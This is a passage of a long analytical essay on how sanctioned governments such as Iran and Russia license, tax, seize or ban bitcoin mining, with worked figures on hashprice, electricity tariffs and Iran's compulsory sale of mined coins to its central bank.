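# When States Take Over Distributed Networks Instead of Suppressing Them: Bitcoin Mining Under Sanctions and the Case of AI Compute

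## How bitcoin mining works and where a government can get hold of it

Bitcoin is a digital currency that runs on a public ledger, a list of every payment in its history. Thousands of computers around the world each hold a copy, and no company or central bank keeps a master version. Bitcoin mining is the computation that adds new blocks of payments to the ledger, and miners earn new coins and fees for doing it. Some governments under economic sanctions, including Iran and Russia, license miners, claim some of the coins or let importers pay foreign suppliers with them. In some cases, state bodies appear to run their own machines. Iran and Russia also shut down mining that they do not control. AI computing power can also be spread across many sites and owners, so a government could face a similar choice between using it and shutting it down.

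### How mining works

To pay in bitcoin, a user broadcasts a signed message to the network. A miner gathers a batch of these waiting payments into a candidate block and tries to make the block valid, which takes an enormous number of guesses. *Bitcoin mining the hard way* (2014), a programmer's walk through the protocol, lists the contents of the short header at the top of each block: a version number, a fingerprint of the previous block, a fingerprint of all the payments in the new one, a timestamp, the current difficulty, and an arbitrary number called the nonce. The machine puts this header through a hash function, a formula that turns any input into a random-looking number. If the result falls below a target, the block is valid. Otherwise, the machine changes the nonce and tries again. Nobody knows a better method than guessing. Every other computer on the network can check a winning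 guess at once, with almost no work, and the miners move on to the next block.

The successful miner collects a subsidy of new coins plus the fees that payers attached to their payments. Blockstream's *Mining* explains that the subsidy halves every 210,000 blocks, which is roughly every four years. It is now 3.125 bitcoins. Fees currently add very little. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) put them at 0.61% of the subsidy for the roughly two weeks to 27 November 2026. A block arrives about every ten minutes, or 144 times a day, so miners worldwide create about 450 new bitcoins a day, and adding machines raises that figure only temporarily.

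Hashrate is the speed at which miners guess. One exahash per second (EH/s) is a billion billion guesses a second. The whole network ran at about 1,033 EH/s on 23 November 2026, according to the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒's *比特幣挖礦難度上調7.61% 全網算力年減8%、礦工收益壓力擴大* (2026). Almost all of that hashrate comes from rigs, specialized machines that can do little except mine. A current model, the Antminer S21 XP, makes 270 trillion guesses a second, but one working alone would take about 73 years, on average, to find a block.

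Small miners join mining pools to receive small, regular payments instead of a rare, large reward. A pool is a service that combines the guesses of many rigs, collects the reward whenever one of them succeeds, and pays each member in proportion to the work contributed. Members prove their work by submitting guesses that miss the real target but meet an easier one.

The difficulty adjustment keeps blocks coming at the same pace when machines join or leave. Every 2,016 blocks, the software on each computer in the network multiplies the old difficulty by two weeks and divides by the time those blocks took. On 27 November 2026 the difficulty rose 7.61%, which means the previous 2,016 blocks had taken about thirteen days. From then on the same rig could expect to earn about 7% fewer coins.

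Difficulty also falls when machines shut down. This happened when China banned mining in 2021, and every rig still running elsewhere earned more. Difficulty took 253 days to regain its old peak, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026). When a country drives out its miners, its share of the 450 coins issued each day therefore goes to miners elsewhere.

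Where rigs run depends mostly on the price of power. *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (Belov, 2026) compares two models after mining revenue fell to a record low on 6 December 2026. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, the S21 XP earned $5.14 a day and used $4.37 of electricity. An older S19K Pro earned $2.28 and used $3.31, so its owner lost about a dollar a day. The newer rig breaks even at about 5.9 cents and the older one at about 3.5, before cooling, repairs, pool charges and the cost of the machine itself. On the same figures, a subsidized tariff of one cent would leave the older rig about $1.60 ahead each day. A government that sets electricity prices can therefore keep machines running that would be scrapped elsewhere, or shut them down by raising the tariff.

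### Financial sanctions and the appeal of new coins

Financial sanctions work mainly through banks. Suppose a firm in Tehran wants to pay a Turkish supplier in dollars for machine parts. Banks outside the United States move dollars through accounts they hold with one another and, at some point in the chain, with banks in the United States. American law requires the banks in the United States to block or refuse the transfer if the payer or the payer's bank is under sanctions, so the supplier isn't paid. Croft (2021), in *Why pariah states no longer fear economic sanctions*, attributes the reach of US sanctions to the dollar's dominance combined with American control over much of the infrastructure of international finance.

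Secondary sanctions, which penalize third-country firms for dealing with a sanctioned party, limit how much switching to another currency helps. In April 2022 BitRiver, a large host of mining machines with operations in Russia, became the first mining company on the U.S. Treasury's sanctions list. Americans could no longer deal with the company, and non-Americans who did so risked sanctions themselves (Lopez-Casero and Furst 2022). A Turkish bank that depends on access to dollars has good reason to turn away a customer like BitRiver without waiting for an order.

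Financial sanctions depend on intermediaries who check the names of the parties to a transaction. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2022) makes this point and describes how mining avoids those intermediaries. A sanctioned country that cannot export its oil or gas can burn it to generate electricity, run mining rigs on that electricity, and receive coins directly on the ledger, outside the financial system where the sanctions apply. No foreign customer has to send a payment into the country. *How Iran uses Bitcoin mining to evade sanctions* (May 2021), by the blockchain analytics firm Elliptic, estimated that generating the electricity Iranian miners used would take about 10 million barrels of crude a year, around 4% of Iran's oil exports in 2020.

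Mining revenue is limited. The IMF put worldwide revenue in 2021 at about $1.4 billion a month, of which Russian miners might have captured close to 11% and Iranian miners 3%, and it judged the flow relatively contained. Revenue is smaller now. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Falls to $40,906.74, On Course for Worst Week* (2026) reported that bitcoin touched that price on 5 December 2026, and near that level all the new coins mined worldwide are worth around $550 million a month.

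New coins are also attractive because they have no earlier transactions, whereas a coin that has passed through a sanctioned exchange carries a record of it. Bitcoin's ledger is public. Chainalysis (2021), another analytics firm, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that anyone can look up the full history of transactions, and that its own data match addresses on the ledger to real exchanges and users. The Hacker News' *Cloud Mining to Launder Cryptocurrency* (2023) quotes Chainalysis describing mining as a source of money with a "totally clean on-chain original source". The same article covers a North Korean hacking group that rented mining power to turn stolen cryptocurrency into new coins, so at least one sanctioned actor has paid for clean coins.

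Carter (2021), in *The Virgin Bitcoin Fallacy*, considers most of this a myth. In pooled mining, the reward usually goes to the pool first, so a miner's coins have already been through at least one transaction. Fees come from coins already in circulation, which have a transaction history. Bitcoin's software also tracks amounts rather than individual coins, and each payment uses up old amounts and creates new ones. Carter, an investor in the industry, had never met a buyer willing to pay extra for coins with no history.

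The argument about fees has weakened since Carter wrote, because fees have fallen from 10–25% of miners' revenue in the months before then to less than 1% today. The argument about pools still holds, but it matters less to a sanctioned state than to a collector of pristine coins. A payout from a big pool links the coins to that pool and its many other members, but it links them to Iran only if a pool, an exchange or an analyst connects the miner's address to a location there. Elliptic sells software that it says can do this for Iranian miners, so it has a reason to overstate how well the software works.

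### From machine to imported goods

Bitcoin has no operator that a government can order to block or redirect payments. An individual pool can refuse to process a payment, but another pool can process it instead. b10c.me's *Fifteen OFAC-sanctioned transactions missing from blocks* compared the blocks that pools produced with the blocks they could have produced. Fifteen payments under US sanctions missed the first block that had room for them, perhaps because a pool had filtered them out or because of ordinary delays. Miners eventually included every sanctioned payment in the sample.

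Governments can get hold of the equipment and businesses around the ledger, though, because all of them are on some state's territory. Following one coin from the machine that earns it to the goods it pays for helps show where they can do this.

The rig usually comes from abroad. Customs officers can count it, tax it or turn it back at the border, and police can seize it afterwards. Foreign governments can also impose sanctions. According to The Record, the Treasury argued in the BitRiver case that mining companies are vulnerable to sanctions because they depend on imported equipment and on payments in ordinary currency. Smuggling weakens these controls, because a rig fits in a spare room and can run unregistered once it is inside the country.

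A government can control mining much more easily through the electricity supply. An S21 XP uses about 87 kilowatt-hours a day and earns nothing while it is off. The power company can meter that load, charge a special tariff for it, or disconnect it. Elliptic reports that Iranian authorities found and shut down thousands of unlicensed mining farms, some of them in mosques, which receive free electricity. A special tariff does little to deter miners who pay nothing for power. When blackouts hit Iranian cities in May 2021, the government announced a four-month ban on all mining.

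Controlling miners through their internet connection is harder by comparison. A rig in a pool exchanges only small amounts of data, and its owner can disguise the traffic. A government can block the addresses of known pools, or it can shut off the internet, which also stops banking and other services that depend on it. In *Iran and cryptocurrency*, Lob (2022) thinks that Iran's internet restrictions have probably hurt its cryptocurrency sector, largely by making skilled young people want to leave. This is a reasonable guess, but Lob does not measure the effect.

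A mined coin sits at an address on the ledger, and only the holder of a private key, a secret number, can spend it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that even after the United States puts an address on its sanctions list, no one can confiscate the coins there without the key. The miner's own government is in much the same position. It can watch coins move, but it cannot tell whose they are unless the miner has declared the address or the pool shares its records. It can, however, fine the miner, withdraw a licence or cut the power, so a tax on coins depends heavily on control of the mining machines and their electricity supply.

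Most miners have to sell at least some coins, because power companies and landlords expect to be paid in ordinary money. The buyer is often an exchange, and exchanges tend to know their customers' names. According to Mishcon de Reya, most of the leverage in sanctions cases is over exchanges, wallet operators and the issuers of stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold the value of a currency, usually the dollar). The home government can license the exchanges, tax the sales, or name the only permitted buyer, as Iran does by requiring licensed miners to sell to the central bank. Foreign governments can put pressure on exchanges in their own territory. Coinbase, a large American exchange, described in its 2021 prospectus how it screened internet and ledger addresses to keep sanctioned users out.

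The last step is buying goods with the coins. Lob recounts that Iran placed its first import order in cryptocurrency, worth $10 million, in August 2022. The foreign supplier has to accept coins or find a broker who will swap them, and the cargo still has to cross a border, where the importing state can inspect and tax it. The coins replace the bank transfer, but a sanctions authority that learns of the deal can still punish the supplier, the broker or the shipper, who are about as exposed as before.

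### Co-optation and suppression

Suppression means trying to stop a network from operating in a territory, by bans, seizures, power cuts or blocking. Co-optation means that a government uses a network it did not build, by licensing it, taking part of its output, running its own machines in it or becoming its customer. A government can do both at once, as Iran did when it licensed some mining farms and raided unlicensed ones. Licensing is usually a means to something else, so it makes more sense to sort co-optation into four forms by what the government gets.

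A government can take part of the output of private miners by taxing them or by requiring them to sell their coins to the central bank or a buyer it approves. The miners buy the rigs and bear the losses, so this costs the treasury little up front, apart from any subsidy on the power. It works only on miners whom officials can find, and leakage, the share of mining that escapes the licence, tax or compulsory sale, reduces the proceeds.

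A state can also exert looser control by directing how the network is used. Private owners keep their coins, and the state influences what they spend them on. Russia's 2024 legislation allowing cryptocurrency in international payments is an example. Fortune (2026) describes it as a response to Western sanctions. The government does not have to collect anything, but it does need firms that find the permitted use worthwhile.

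A state that runs its own mining machines receives the coins directly, but it has to pay for the machines and give up whatever else the electricity could have earned. It can be hard for outsiders to establish who owns a mine. Elliptic mentions one large Iranian facility, in the Rafsanjan Special Economic Zone, that was reportedly a joint project with a "military organization". That description does not establish who owned the machines or who kept the coins.

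Finally, a state can buy what the network offers, as any user can, without having miners at home. Iran's central bank bought more than $500 million of USDT, a dollar stablecoin issued by Tether, according to an Elliptic study summarized in Bloomberg's *Iran Turns to Crypto Assets to Offset Rial Crisis, Report Says* (2026). Buying gives the state no control over the network, and buying a stablecoin also makes it dependent on the issuer, which can often freeze tokens that a customer already holds.

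## When taking a share pays better than a ban

A government that finds miners on its grid can compare what it could collect from them with what the same electricity would earn without them. Both amounts can be measured in dollars per megawatt-hour (MWh), the unit power stations and large customers use to trade electricity.

### What mining earns from a megawatt-hour

Miners quote their revenue as hashprice, the dollars earned in a day by one petahash per second (PH/s), which is a million billion guesses a second. CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained* (2026) defines it as one day's new coins and fees, multiplied by the price of bitcoin and divided by the whole network's hashrate. Hashprice is the same for rigs in Siberia and Texas, and a government can do almost nothing to change it.

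Electricity comes in through the efficiency of the rig. Write h for hashprice and e for the joules of energy a rig uses per terahash, which is a thousand billion guesses. A petahash is 1,000 terahashes, so one PH/s draws 1,000 × e watts, or e kilowatts. In 24 hours it uses 0.024 × e MWh and earns h dollars. Therefore:

revenue per MWh = h / (0.024 × e)

At a hashprice of $35 per PH/s per day, older rigs that need 25 joules per terahash use 0.6 MWh a day for each PH/s, so they earn about $58 per MWh.

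Hashprice has since fallen well below $35. It was $40.24 on 1 October 2026 and $33.18 a month later, according to 品傳媒's *比特幣礦工10月收入12.15億美元創11個月高 算力價格卻月減逾17%* (2026). CoinLab calculated about $25.70 for 30 November, and Belov reported $19.04 for 6 December from an index run by Luxor, a mining services company. The formula turns those figures into the following revenue per MWh:

| Date in 2026 | Hashprice | Older rig (25 J/TH) | Antminer S21 XP (13.5 J/TH) |
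|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October | $40.24 | $67 | $124 |
| 1 November | $33.18 | $55 | $102 |
| 30 November | $25.70 | $43 | $79 |
| 6 December | $19.04 | $32 | $59 |

Revenue per MWh fell by more than half in just over two months, so a treasury that relies on a share of mining has a very unsteady income. The drop hurts miners first. *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series* (Harper, Dorey and colleagues, 2026) estimated that miners worldwide paid about $46 per MWh for power in June. At that cost and December's hashprice, only rigs that use less than about 17 joules per terahash earn enough to cover their electricity.

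The government can't collect all of this revenue. A miner also has to pay for the machine, cooling, repairs and staff, and won't stay without some profit. Suppose, for illustration, that these costs and the minimum profit come to $20 per MWh for a new rig. The state could then take at most $39 per MWh in December ($59 minus $20) through the power price, taxes and any margin on the coins combined.

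### What else the power could earn

If a neighboring country would pay $50 per MWh at the border, the state should export the power, because it would earn only $39 from mining, even with the newest rigs. If the only other customer is a local factory on a subsidized tariff of $20, mining looks better. But the tariff understates the factory's value, since a factory such as an aluminum smelter also employs people and may sell its metal abroad. If the alternative is to spill water past a dam or flare gas at a wellhead, the state earns nothing from the power, so almost any payment from miners is a gain.

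Sanctions on energy exports push a country toward that last case. A barrel of crude oil holds about 1.7 MWh of heat, which a power station with 35% efficiency turns into roughly 0.6 MWh of electricity. Harper and colleagues put Brent crude, the international benchmark, at about $78 a barrel in early July 2026. At that price, generating a MWh uses about $130 worth of oil, more than twice what the S21 XP earned per MWh in December, so a country free to sell its oil would lose heavily by mining with it.

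Now suppose sanctions force the seller to offer discounts and pay middlemen and shippers extra. At December's hashprice, burning the oil to mine with new rigs brings in more than exporting it if exports net less than about $35 a barrel. With older rigs, the threshold is about $19. These figures ignore the cost of the rigs and the power station, so the true thresholds are lower. Few sellers accept such prices on their whole output, but unsold barrels earn nothing, so mining makes sense for the fuel left over after a sanctioned country has exported what it can.

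The IMF warned about this use of mining in April 2022. The IMF's *The Financial Stability Implications of the War in Ukraine* (2022) adds that miners collect fees directly from users, so someone making an ordinary bitcoin payment might be paying a sanctioned government. The IMF's figures imply at most about $154 million a month for Russian miners in 2021 and $42 million for Iranian ones. A day after the warning, the U.S. Treasury sanctioned the mining host BitRiver, saying that such companies "help Russia monetize its natural resources", according to the Taipei Times.

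Miners elsewhere have found a better use for their electricity. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, counts more than $70 billion of contracts for listed mining companies to host AI and similar computing. A government that cannot easily import AI chips gives up less by leaving a good site to bitcoin than one with free access to them.

The value of power also changes by the hour, and evidence from Texas suggests that miners will adapt if peak power costs enough. The state's grid operator bills large customers for transmission according to their demand in the busiest quarter-hour of each summer month, so miners switch off on days that might contain it. Harper and colleagues attribute part of a 10% fall in mining difficulty in June 2026 to those shutdowns. The economist Alex de Vries, quoted in Tully (2022), *Bitcoin mining is being banned in countries across the globe*, argued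 that miners have no incentive to switch off at peak times because an idle rig earns nothing. He was right about miners on a flat tariff, but a government that charges enough at peak hours can sell miners its surplus and still have the power back when households need it. The miner then has fewer hours over which to recover the cost of the rig, which leaves less for the state to take.

### What China's ban achieved

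China carried out the largest ban on Bitcoin mining. Its miners had about three-quarters of the world's hashrate in September 2019 and a little under half in April 2021. In May 2021 the central government announced a crackdown on mining, provinces cut miners off over the following weeks, and a full ban followed in September.

Many machines moved abroad. Tully reports that about 90,000 rigs went to Kazakhstan within a few months. The United States gained most. *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world's #1 Bitcoin miner* (Mathis, 2021) puts the US share of Bitcoin mining at 35.4% at the end of August, more than double the April figure. The Taipei Times reports that North American miners made a windfall of billions of dollars from the fall in competition.

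Kazakhstan began 2021 with plenty of spare generating capacity, but it ran out quickly. Newly arrived miners helped push electricity use up by 8% that year, compared with the usual 1 or 2%, and blackouts began in July. By September the government was rationing power to 50 registered miners. It has since also required miners to sell coins through its financial center in Astana, and Philpot estimates that Kazakh hashrate fell 29% in the year to mid-2026. Low hashprices explain some of that fall, but any government is limited in how much it can take from miners who can move or hide.

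Mining in China did not end. On the mining map published by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), China's share fell to almost zero in July and August 2021, then jumped above 20% in September. CCAF doubts that anybody could build hidden sites on that scale in a month. More likely, many miners never stopped, but concealed their location for two months and then grew less careful. A large part of the shutdown was still real, because worldwide mining difficulty, which does not depend on where miners claim to be, fell that summer.

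Five years after banning Bitcoin mining, China is the third-largest mining country. Philpot put the United States at 37.4% of world hashrate in spring 2026, Russia at 16.9% and China at 12.0%, or about 120 EH/s. By summer the figures were 36.7%, 17.2% and 12.2%. Before the ban, China had a little under half of a world total that was below 200 EH/s. Its miners therefore make more guesses per second now than they did then, though on much more efficient machines.

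Some of this mining is reportedly in Xinjiang, a vast, thinly populated northwestern region with abundant energy. In *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025), people in the equipment trade said brokers were shipping notable batches of rigs there, but Miner Weekly could not confirm this. Philpot later reported that enforcement in Xinjiang in December 2025 took about 13% of China's capacity offline.

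Whether China's ban failed depends on what it was for. It did not weaken bitcoin, and it left the state without a share of coins now worth roughly $2.2 million a day. But it cut China's share of world mining by about three-quarters, and the government had little use for the money. A little under half of world mining revenue, at the 2021 average, came to less than $8 billion a year, while China exported about $3.4 trillion in goods. Mining also lets people get around Beijing's limits on taking money out of the country, because they can turn electricity paid for in yuan into an asset they can sell abroad.

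### How far to trust the country figures

Nobody counts mining rigs directly, so CCAF asked mining pools where their members connected from. Each pool used its members' internet addresses to compute totals by country and shared only those totals. Three or four pools took part at a time, together accounting for 32 to 38% of world hashrate, and CCAF scaled the result up to the whole network. Its description of the method covers only the period up to January 2022.

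Miners can hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes traffic appear to come from another country. CCAF noticed persistently high shares for Germany and Ireland, where it knew of no meaningful mining. The sample was also skewed toward pools once headquartered in China. CCAF argues that the errors are moderate in normal times, because a VPN slows the connection and costs the miner some revenue. That argument is weaker after a ban, when miners have a strong reason to accept the delay.

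The 2026 figures come from Hashrate Index, Luxor's data service. *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (Hashrate Index, 2026) describes them as a weighted blend of pool data, trade in mining machines, and use of firmware, the software that controls a rig. Using several kinds of evidence makes it harder for a miner to stay out of the data by faking an address. But Luxor sells machines, firmware and pool services, so it probably knows most about countries where it has customers and least about places where miners hide or sanctions keep American firms away.

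The published numbers don't always agree, either. Hashrate Index put China's share at 11.7% in January 2026, but Philpot reported that it fell 1.35 points between January and April to 12.0%, which is still above the Hashrate Index figure. Philpot also writes that Iran never had more than about 1% of the network, whereas the Cambridge data behind the IMF's estimate put it at 3% in August 2021. Philpot's current figure for Iran, after the American and Israeli strikes of February 2026, is about 2 EH/s, or 0.2%. The data are good enough to show that Russia has more hashrate than China and that both have far more than Iran, but a one-point change from one quarter to the next means very little.

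### Malaysia and stolen power

Malaysia allows mining but has spent years raiding miners who steal electricity. The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026) reports the totals a deputy minister gave in July. ChinaTechNews's *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) gives the exact count of 75,578 machines seized in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026. That is about 25 machines per raid and one arrest for every 120 machines. Police have crushed some rigs with a steamroller in front of the press.

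The miners bypass their meters or tap power lines directly. ChinaTechNews reports that the energy ministry linked about $1.1 billion of losses over five years to about 14,000 illegal sites. The national utility detected 610 cases of electricity theft for mining in 2018 and 2,397 in 2024, though part of the rise may be due to closer inspections.

Taking a share of the coins would not fix this. Philpot estimates all mining in Malaysia at about 6 EH/s, which would earn about $42 million a year at December's hashprice, while the losses averaged $220 million a year. Hashprice was higher for most of that period, and the estimate surely misses some hidden rigs, but a tax on the coins could hardly have covered the stolen power. Malaysia does better by making miners pay for their electricity, and many of them would then have no reason to mine there. After a raid, an owner who loses 25 machines and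 avoids arrest can start again, because old rigs are cheap and even a bad one makes money on free power.

### Tor: paying for a network and taking nothing from it

A state can also gain from a network that produces nothing taxable. Tor, an anonymity network, passes a user's traffic through several computers run by volunteers, so that no single computer reveals both who is connecting and what they are connecting to. Researchers at the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory devised the underlying method in the 1990s. A nonprofit now maintains the software, and US government agencies have provided much of its funding for most of its existence.

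Tor gives the US government a way to help people in censored countries reach blocked websites, and cover for its own officials and investigators online, though the government does not own the traffic. That cover depends on other people using Tor. If only American agents used it, anyone who saw a Tor connection would know an American agent had made it, so taking the network over would destroy much of its value to the government. Criminals also use Tor, and documents leaked in 2013 showed that the National Security Agency was trying to identify Tor users while other parts of the government paid for Tor's development.

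### Conditions that favor co-optation

Whether taking a share pays better than a ban depends mostly on whether the state has spare energy. The head of Iceland's national power company told Fortune, "Nobody would build a power plant for Bitcoin." At $32 to $59 per MWh, mining earns too little to justify one. Mining makes money for a state that already has plants and fuel it cannot put to better use. The surplus also has to last, which it did not in Kazakhstan.

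A shortage of foreign currency, which China did not have in 2021, makes the coins more valuable to the government. If importers would pay the equivalent of $1.30 in local money for every dollar they can spend abroad, $39 worth of coins is worth about $51 to the government, less whatever a broker charges to turn them into goods. The premium applies only to what the state receives in coins, because a miner who pays a higher electricity bill in local money brings in no foreign currency.

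The state also has to be able to claim the output. Suppose that, of 100 MWh used for mining, 40 MWh is used outside the licence system and earns the state nothing, while the other 60 MWh earns it $39 each. The state collects $2,340. A ban as effective as China's, which stopped about three-quarters of the mining, would free 75 MWh. The ban would bring in more than licensing if the state could sell that power for more than about $31 per MWh. If a ban stopped only half the mining, the price would have to exceed about $47. Enforcement costs would raise both figures. A government can improve on either policy by licensing the miners it can find and raiding the rest.

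Political risk can outweigh all of this. Households that lose power blame the miners and whoever licensed them, and Iran suspended even licensed mining during its 2021 blackouts. Central banks worry about money leaving the country. Russia's central bank proposed a complete ban in January 2022, but the government did not adopt it. Licensing also creates a list of companies that foreign governments can sanction. A state already cut off from Western banks has less to lose from such sanctions than one whose banks still depend on dollars.

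## Iran's licences and the compulsory sale of coins to the central bank

Iran had little to lose by registering its miners, because the United States had already left the nuclear agreement in 2018 and reimposed sanctions on Iranian oil, shipping and banking. A currency crisis accompanied the sanctions. In April 2018 an anti-money-laundering council had the central bank bar financial institutions from handling cryptocurrencies, which Bitcoin Magazine's *State Document Reveals Details of Iran’s Cryptocurrency Mining Regulations* calls a misguided attempt to stop money leaving the country. The same year, parliament's research center recommended cryptocurrency as a way around the sanctions, according to Financial Tribune's *Banks and Forex Shops Can Use Digital Assets to Pay for Imports*. The rules that followed are meant to serve both aims by discouraging Iranians from moving savings into coins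 and steering newly mined coins toward importers.

### Mining as a licensed industry

President Hassan Rouhani's cabinet recognized mining as an industry on 28 July 2019, according to the Spanish-language news site CriptoNoticias. *Iran Will Not Recognize Crypto Trades, New Law Clarifies* (Shome, 2019) reported that the government would not recognize trades in the coins and the central bank would not guarantee their value. But the cabinet didn't outlaw owning coins, and miners could still sell theirs for rials or dollars at market prices.

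The industry ministry then drafted the licence as two permits. The first, to set up a mining business, required a business plan with estimates of investment, jobs, capacity and the value of the machinery. The second, to start operating, required the owner to declare how many machines the farm had, who made them and how much power they used. Each permit lasted 12 months, and renewing the operating permit required a visit from an inspector.

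The draft also set a minimum size of 30 kilowatts, roughly what eight of today's S21 XP rigs use, so someone running two machines at home could not apply for a licence. The location rules were less clear. FinTech Global's *Iranian government issues new rules for its domestic cryptocurrency market* (2019) describes a ban on mining within 30 kilometers of provincial centers, with Tehran and Esfahan as exceptions. The ministry's draft, however, let farms on industrial land operate inside or outside big cities.

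Counts of licensed miners vary widely. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran* mentions more than 1,000 licences in October 2020, including one for the Turkish company Iminer. Weeks later, Omid Alavi, who ran a licensed farm, said in an interview for Bitcoin Magazine's *Is Iran Becoming A Bitcoin Nation?* that there were only 14 legal mining centers. The two-part licence probably explains much of the gap, because a company could get permission to set up and never start operating. Officials counted 24 permitted centers with 310 megawatts of demand in 2021, and 118 centers by June 2022.

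### A tariff tied to the export price

Before 2019, miners often bought industrial power for less than 2 cents per kilowatt-hour. The cabinet decided that licensed miners should pay the average price Iran gets for exported electricity. Miners who generated their own power from gas would pay 70% of its export price. Hamed Salehi, an Iranian cryptocurrency researcher, told Bitcoin Magazine that private estimates put the electricity price at 5 to 7 cents, compared with 3.5 to 5 cents in neighboring countries.

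The energy ministry varied the price of electricity by season. Financial Tribune's *Cryptocurrency Mining in Limbo* gives 4,800 rials per kilowatt-hour for autumn, winter and spring, half the export rate, and 19,300 rials from June to September, twice the export rate. A farm that ran all year would have paid about 9,600 rials on average, roughly the export rate. CoinGeek's *Crypto miners in Iran face new energy tariffs* puts the yearly average at eight cents per kilowatt-hour. A farm that shut down for the summer would have paid about four cents, about the same as in neighboring countries, but its machines would have stood idle for a third of the year.

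In 2021 the ministry replaced these prices with a base rate of 16,574 rials. Miners would pay half of that when household demand was low and double when power plants ran short of gas or the grid was strained, according to Financial Tribune's *New Rules for Cryptomining*. The utility would disconnect them at the worst peaks. The ministry would update the base rate every three months using the exchange rate on NIMA, the central bank's online platform where exporters sell foreign currency to importers. Even the new off-peak price, about 8,300 rials, was over 70% higher than the old one. Miners could avoid some of this by building their own renewable or small gas-fired plants, or by paying for energy savings elsewhere. One scheme would have cut peak tariffs by up to 47% for miners who helped replace a million old air conditioners.

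Under American sanctions, Iran could not bring home what it earned from exporting gas and electricity, as Shahab Javanmardi, a member of Iran's chamber of commerce, pointed out. This weakens the case for charging miners the export price, which rests on the state being able to sell the power abroad instead. If the money is stuck in a foreign account, the export price overstates what the state gives up, and a lower tariff might have brought in more usable foreign currency. But a lower tariff would also have attracted more miners to a grid that was already short of power in summer and winter.

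In October 2026, licensed farms were still paying the export tariff, then about 10 cents, according to Mohammad Allahdad, head of the state power company Tavanir (عسگری, 2026, *استخراج غیرمجاز رمزارز سالانه 2.5میلیارد دلار به کشور خسارت می‌زند*). He said these farms make up a very small share of Iranian mining.

### From a tax break to a compulsory sale

The 2019 rules already pushed miners to hand over their earnings by exempting the proceeds from tax if miners brought them home through NIMA. But NIMA's exchange rate was below the open-market rate, so miners who used the exemption lost money on the exchange. Miners also complained that the cabinet's directive did not let them buy foreign currency at the same low rate to import machines.

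In October 2020, at the joint request of the central bank and the energy ministry, the cabinet went further and required licensed miners to supply their coins directly to channels chosen by the central bank. YJC's *Iran allows exclusive use of cryptocurrencies to fund imports* (2020) reports that miners could exchange legally mined coins only to finance imports.

News reports of the amendment's energy-based limit are hard to reconcile. Iran's state news agency, IRNA, reported that the energy ministry would use each farm's power consumption to calculate how much it could mine, and that the farm should not mine more. The state broadcaster Press TV described a cap on the amount of cryptocurrency, based on how much subsidized energy the miner had used. Under IRNA's account, the central bank would get every coin a licensed farm could lawfully produce, whereas Press TV's wording could allow miners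 to keep anything above the cap.

Energy use alone is a poor measure of output, because an older 25-joule rig earns only 54% as many coins as an S21 XP with the same electricity. The ministry would have to combine the meter reading with the list of machines in the operating permit, and check that the owner hadn't swapped them since the last inspection. It could then estimate how many coins a farm should deliver and notice if a large share were missing.

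The cabinet did not set the price. A miner's payment in rials depends on the dollar value the buyer assigns to the coins and the exchange rate used to convert those dollars into rials. Alireza Shamkhi, a cryptocurrency analyst, complained that the rule specified neither, Asharq Al-Awsat reports. The central bank was supposed to publish details later. Alavi assumed the price would be unfavourable and predicted that legal production would fall, because no miner wanted to sell "at this rate".

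Ziya Sadr, a bitcoin user in Tehran interviewed alongside Alavi, doubted that the central bank would touch the coins. Sadr guessed that the system would resemble NIMA, with the bank setting rates and the coins going straight from miner to importer. Importers would then get cheap foreign currency and the treasury would earn nothing from the sale, whereas the central bank would profit if it bought coins below their market value and kept them. Sadr also saw an advantage for the few miners who wanted to stay legal, since they had been running into trouble with the authorities when they tried to sell.

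### A licensed miner's month

The example below applies the 2020 rule to October 2026 prices. The tariff and hashprice are reported figures, while the farm's size, the terms of sale and the two exchange rates are assumed. The exchange rates are round numbers chosen to give a 20% gap. The example also assumes that the utility converts the tariff into rials at the official rate, as the 2021 rules implied.

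| Step | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used | 100 Antminer S21 XPs running nonstop for 30 days (assumed) | 262 MWh |
| Power bill in dollars | Export tariff of 10 cents per kWh (reported) | $26,244 |
| Power bill in rials | Official rate of 800,000 rials per dollar (assumed) | 21.0 billion rials |
| Value of coins mined | 27 PH/s at the 1 October hashprice of $40.24 (reported), held all month (assumed) | $32,594 |
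| Payment from the central bank | Full dollar value of all the coins, at the official rate (assumed) | 26.1 billion rials |
| Left after the power bill | 26.1 billion minus 21.0 billion | 5.1 billion rials |
| Payment in a free sale | Open-market rate of 1,000,000 rials per dollar (assumed) | 32.6 billion rials |
| Left after the power bill | 32.6 billion minus 21.0 billion | 11.6 billion rials |

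The compulsory sale costs this miner 6.5 billion rials. That is 20% of the value of the coins but 56% of what would have been left after paying for power, because the power bill is the same whoever buys the coins. If machines, cooling, repairs, staff and a minimum profit come to $20 per MWh, as assumed earlier, they add another 5.2 billion rials. The miner would still have 6.4 billion rials left after selling freely, but would fall slightly short of covering that 5.2 billion after selling to the central bank.

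Being paid in rials adds to the miner's loss. Rigs come from abroad, so the miner eventually needs dollars. A miner who sells $1,000 of coins for 800 million rials can buy back only $800 on the open market, or less if the rial falls before the money arrives.

When mining revenue drops, the electricity tariff hurts a farm more than the compulsory sale does. At the hashprice of 1 November, the coins would fetch 21.5 billion rials from the central bank, barely more than the power bill. At the hashprice of 6 December, they would fetch 12.3 billion from the bank or 15.4 billion on the open market, so the farm would lose money either way. If the half-price rate of 2021 still applies when demand is low, the bill falls to 10.5 billion and the farm can keep running whichever way it sells, but Allahdad mentioned only the export tariff. When revenue is this low, sensible licensed miners paying the full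 price would produce no coins for the central bank to buy.

### Paying for imports

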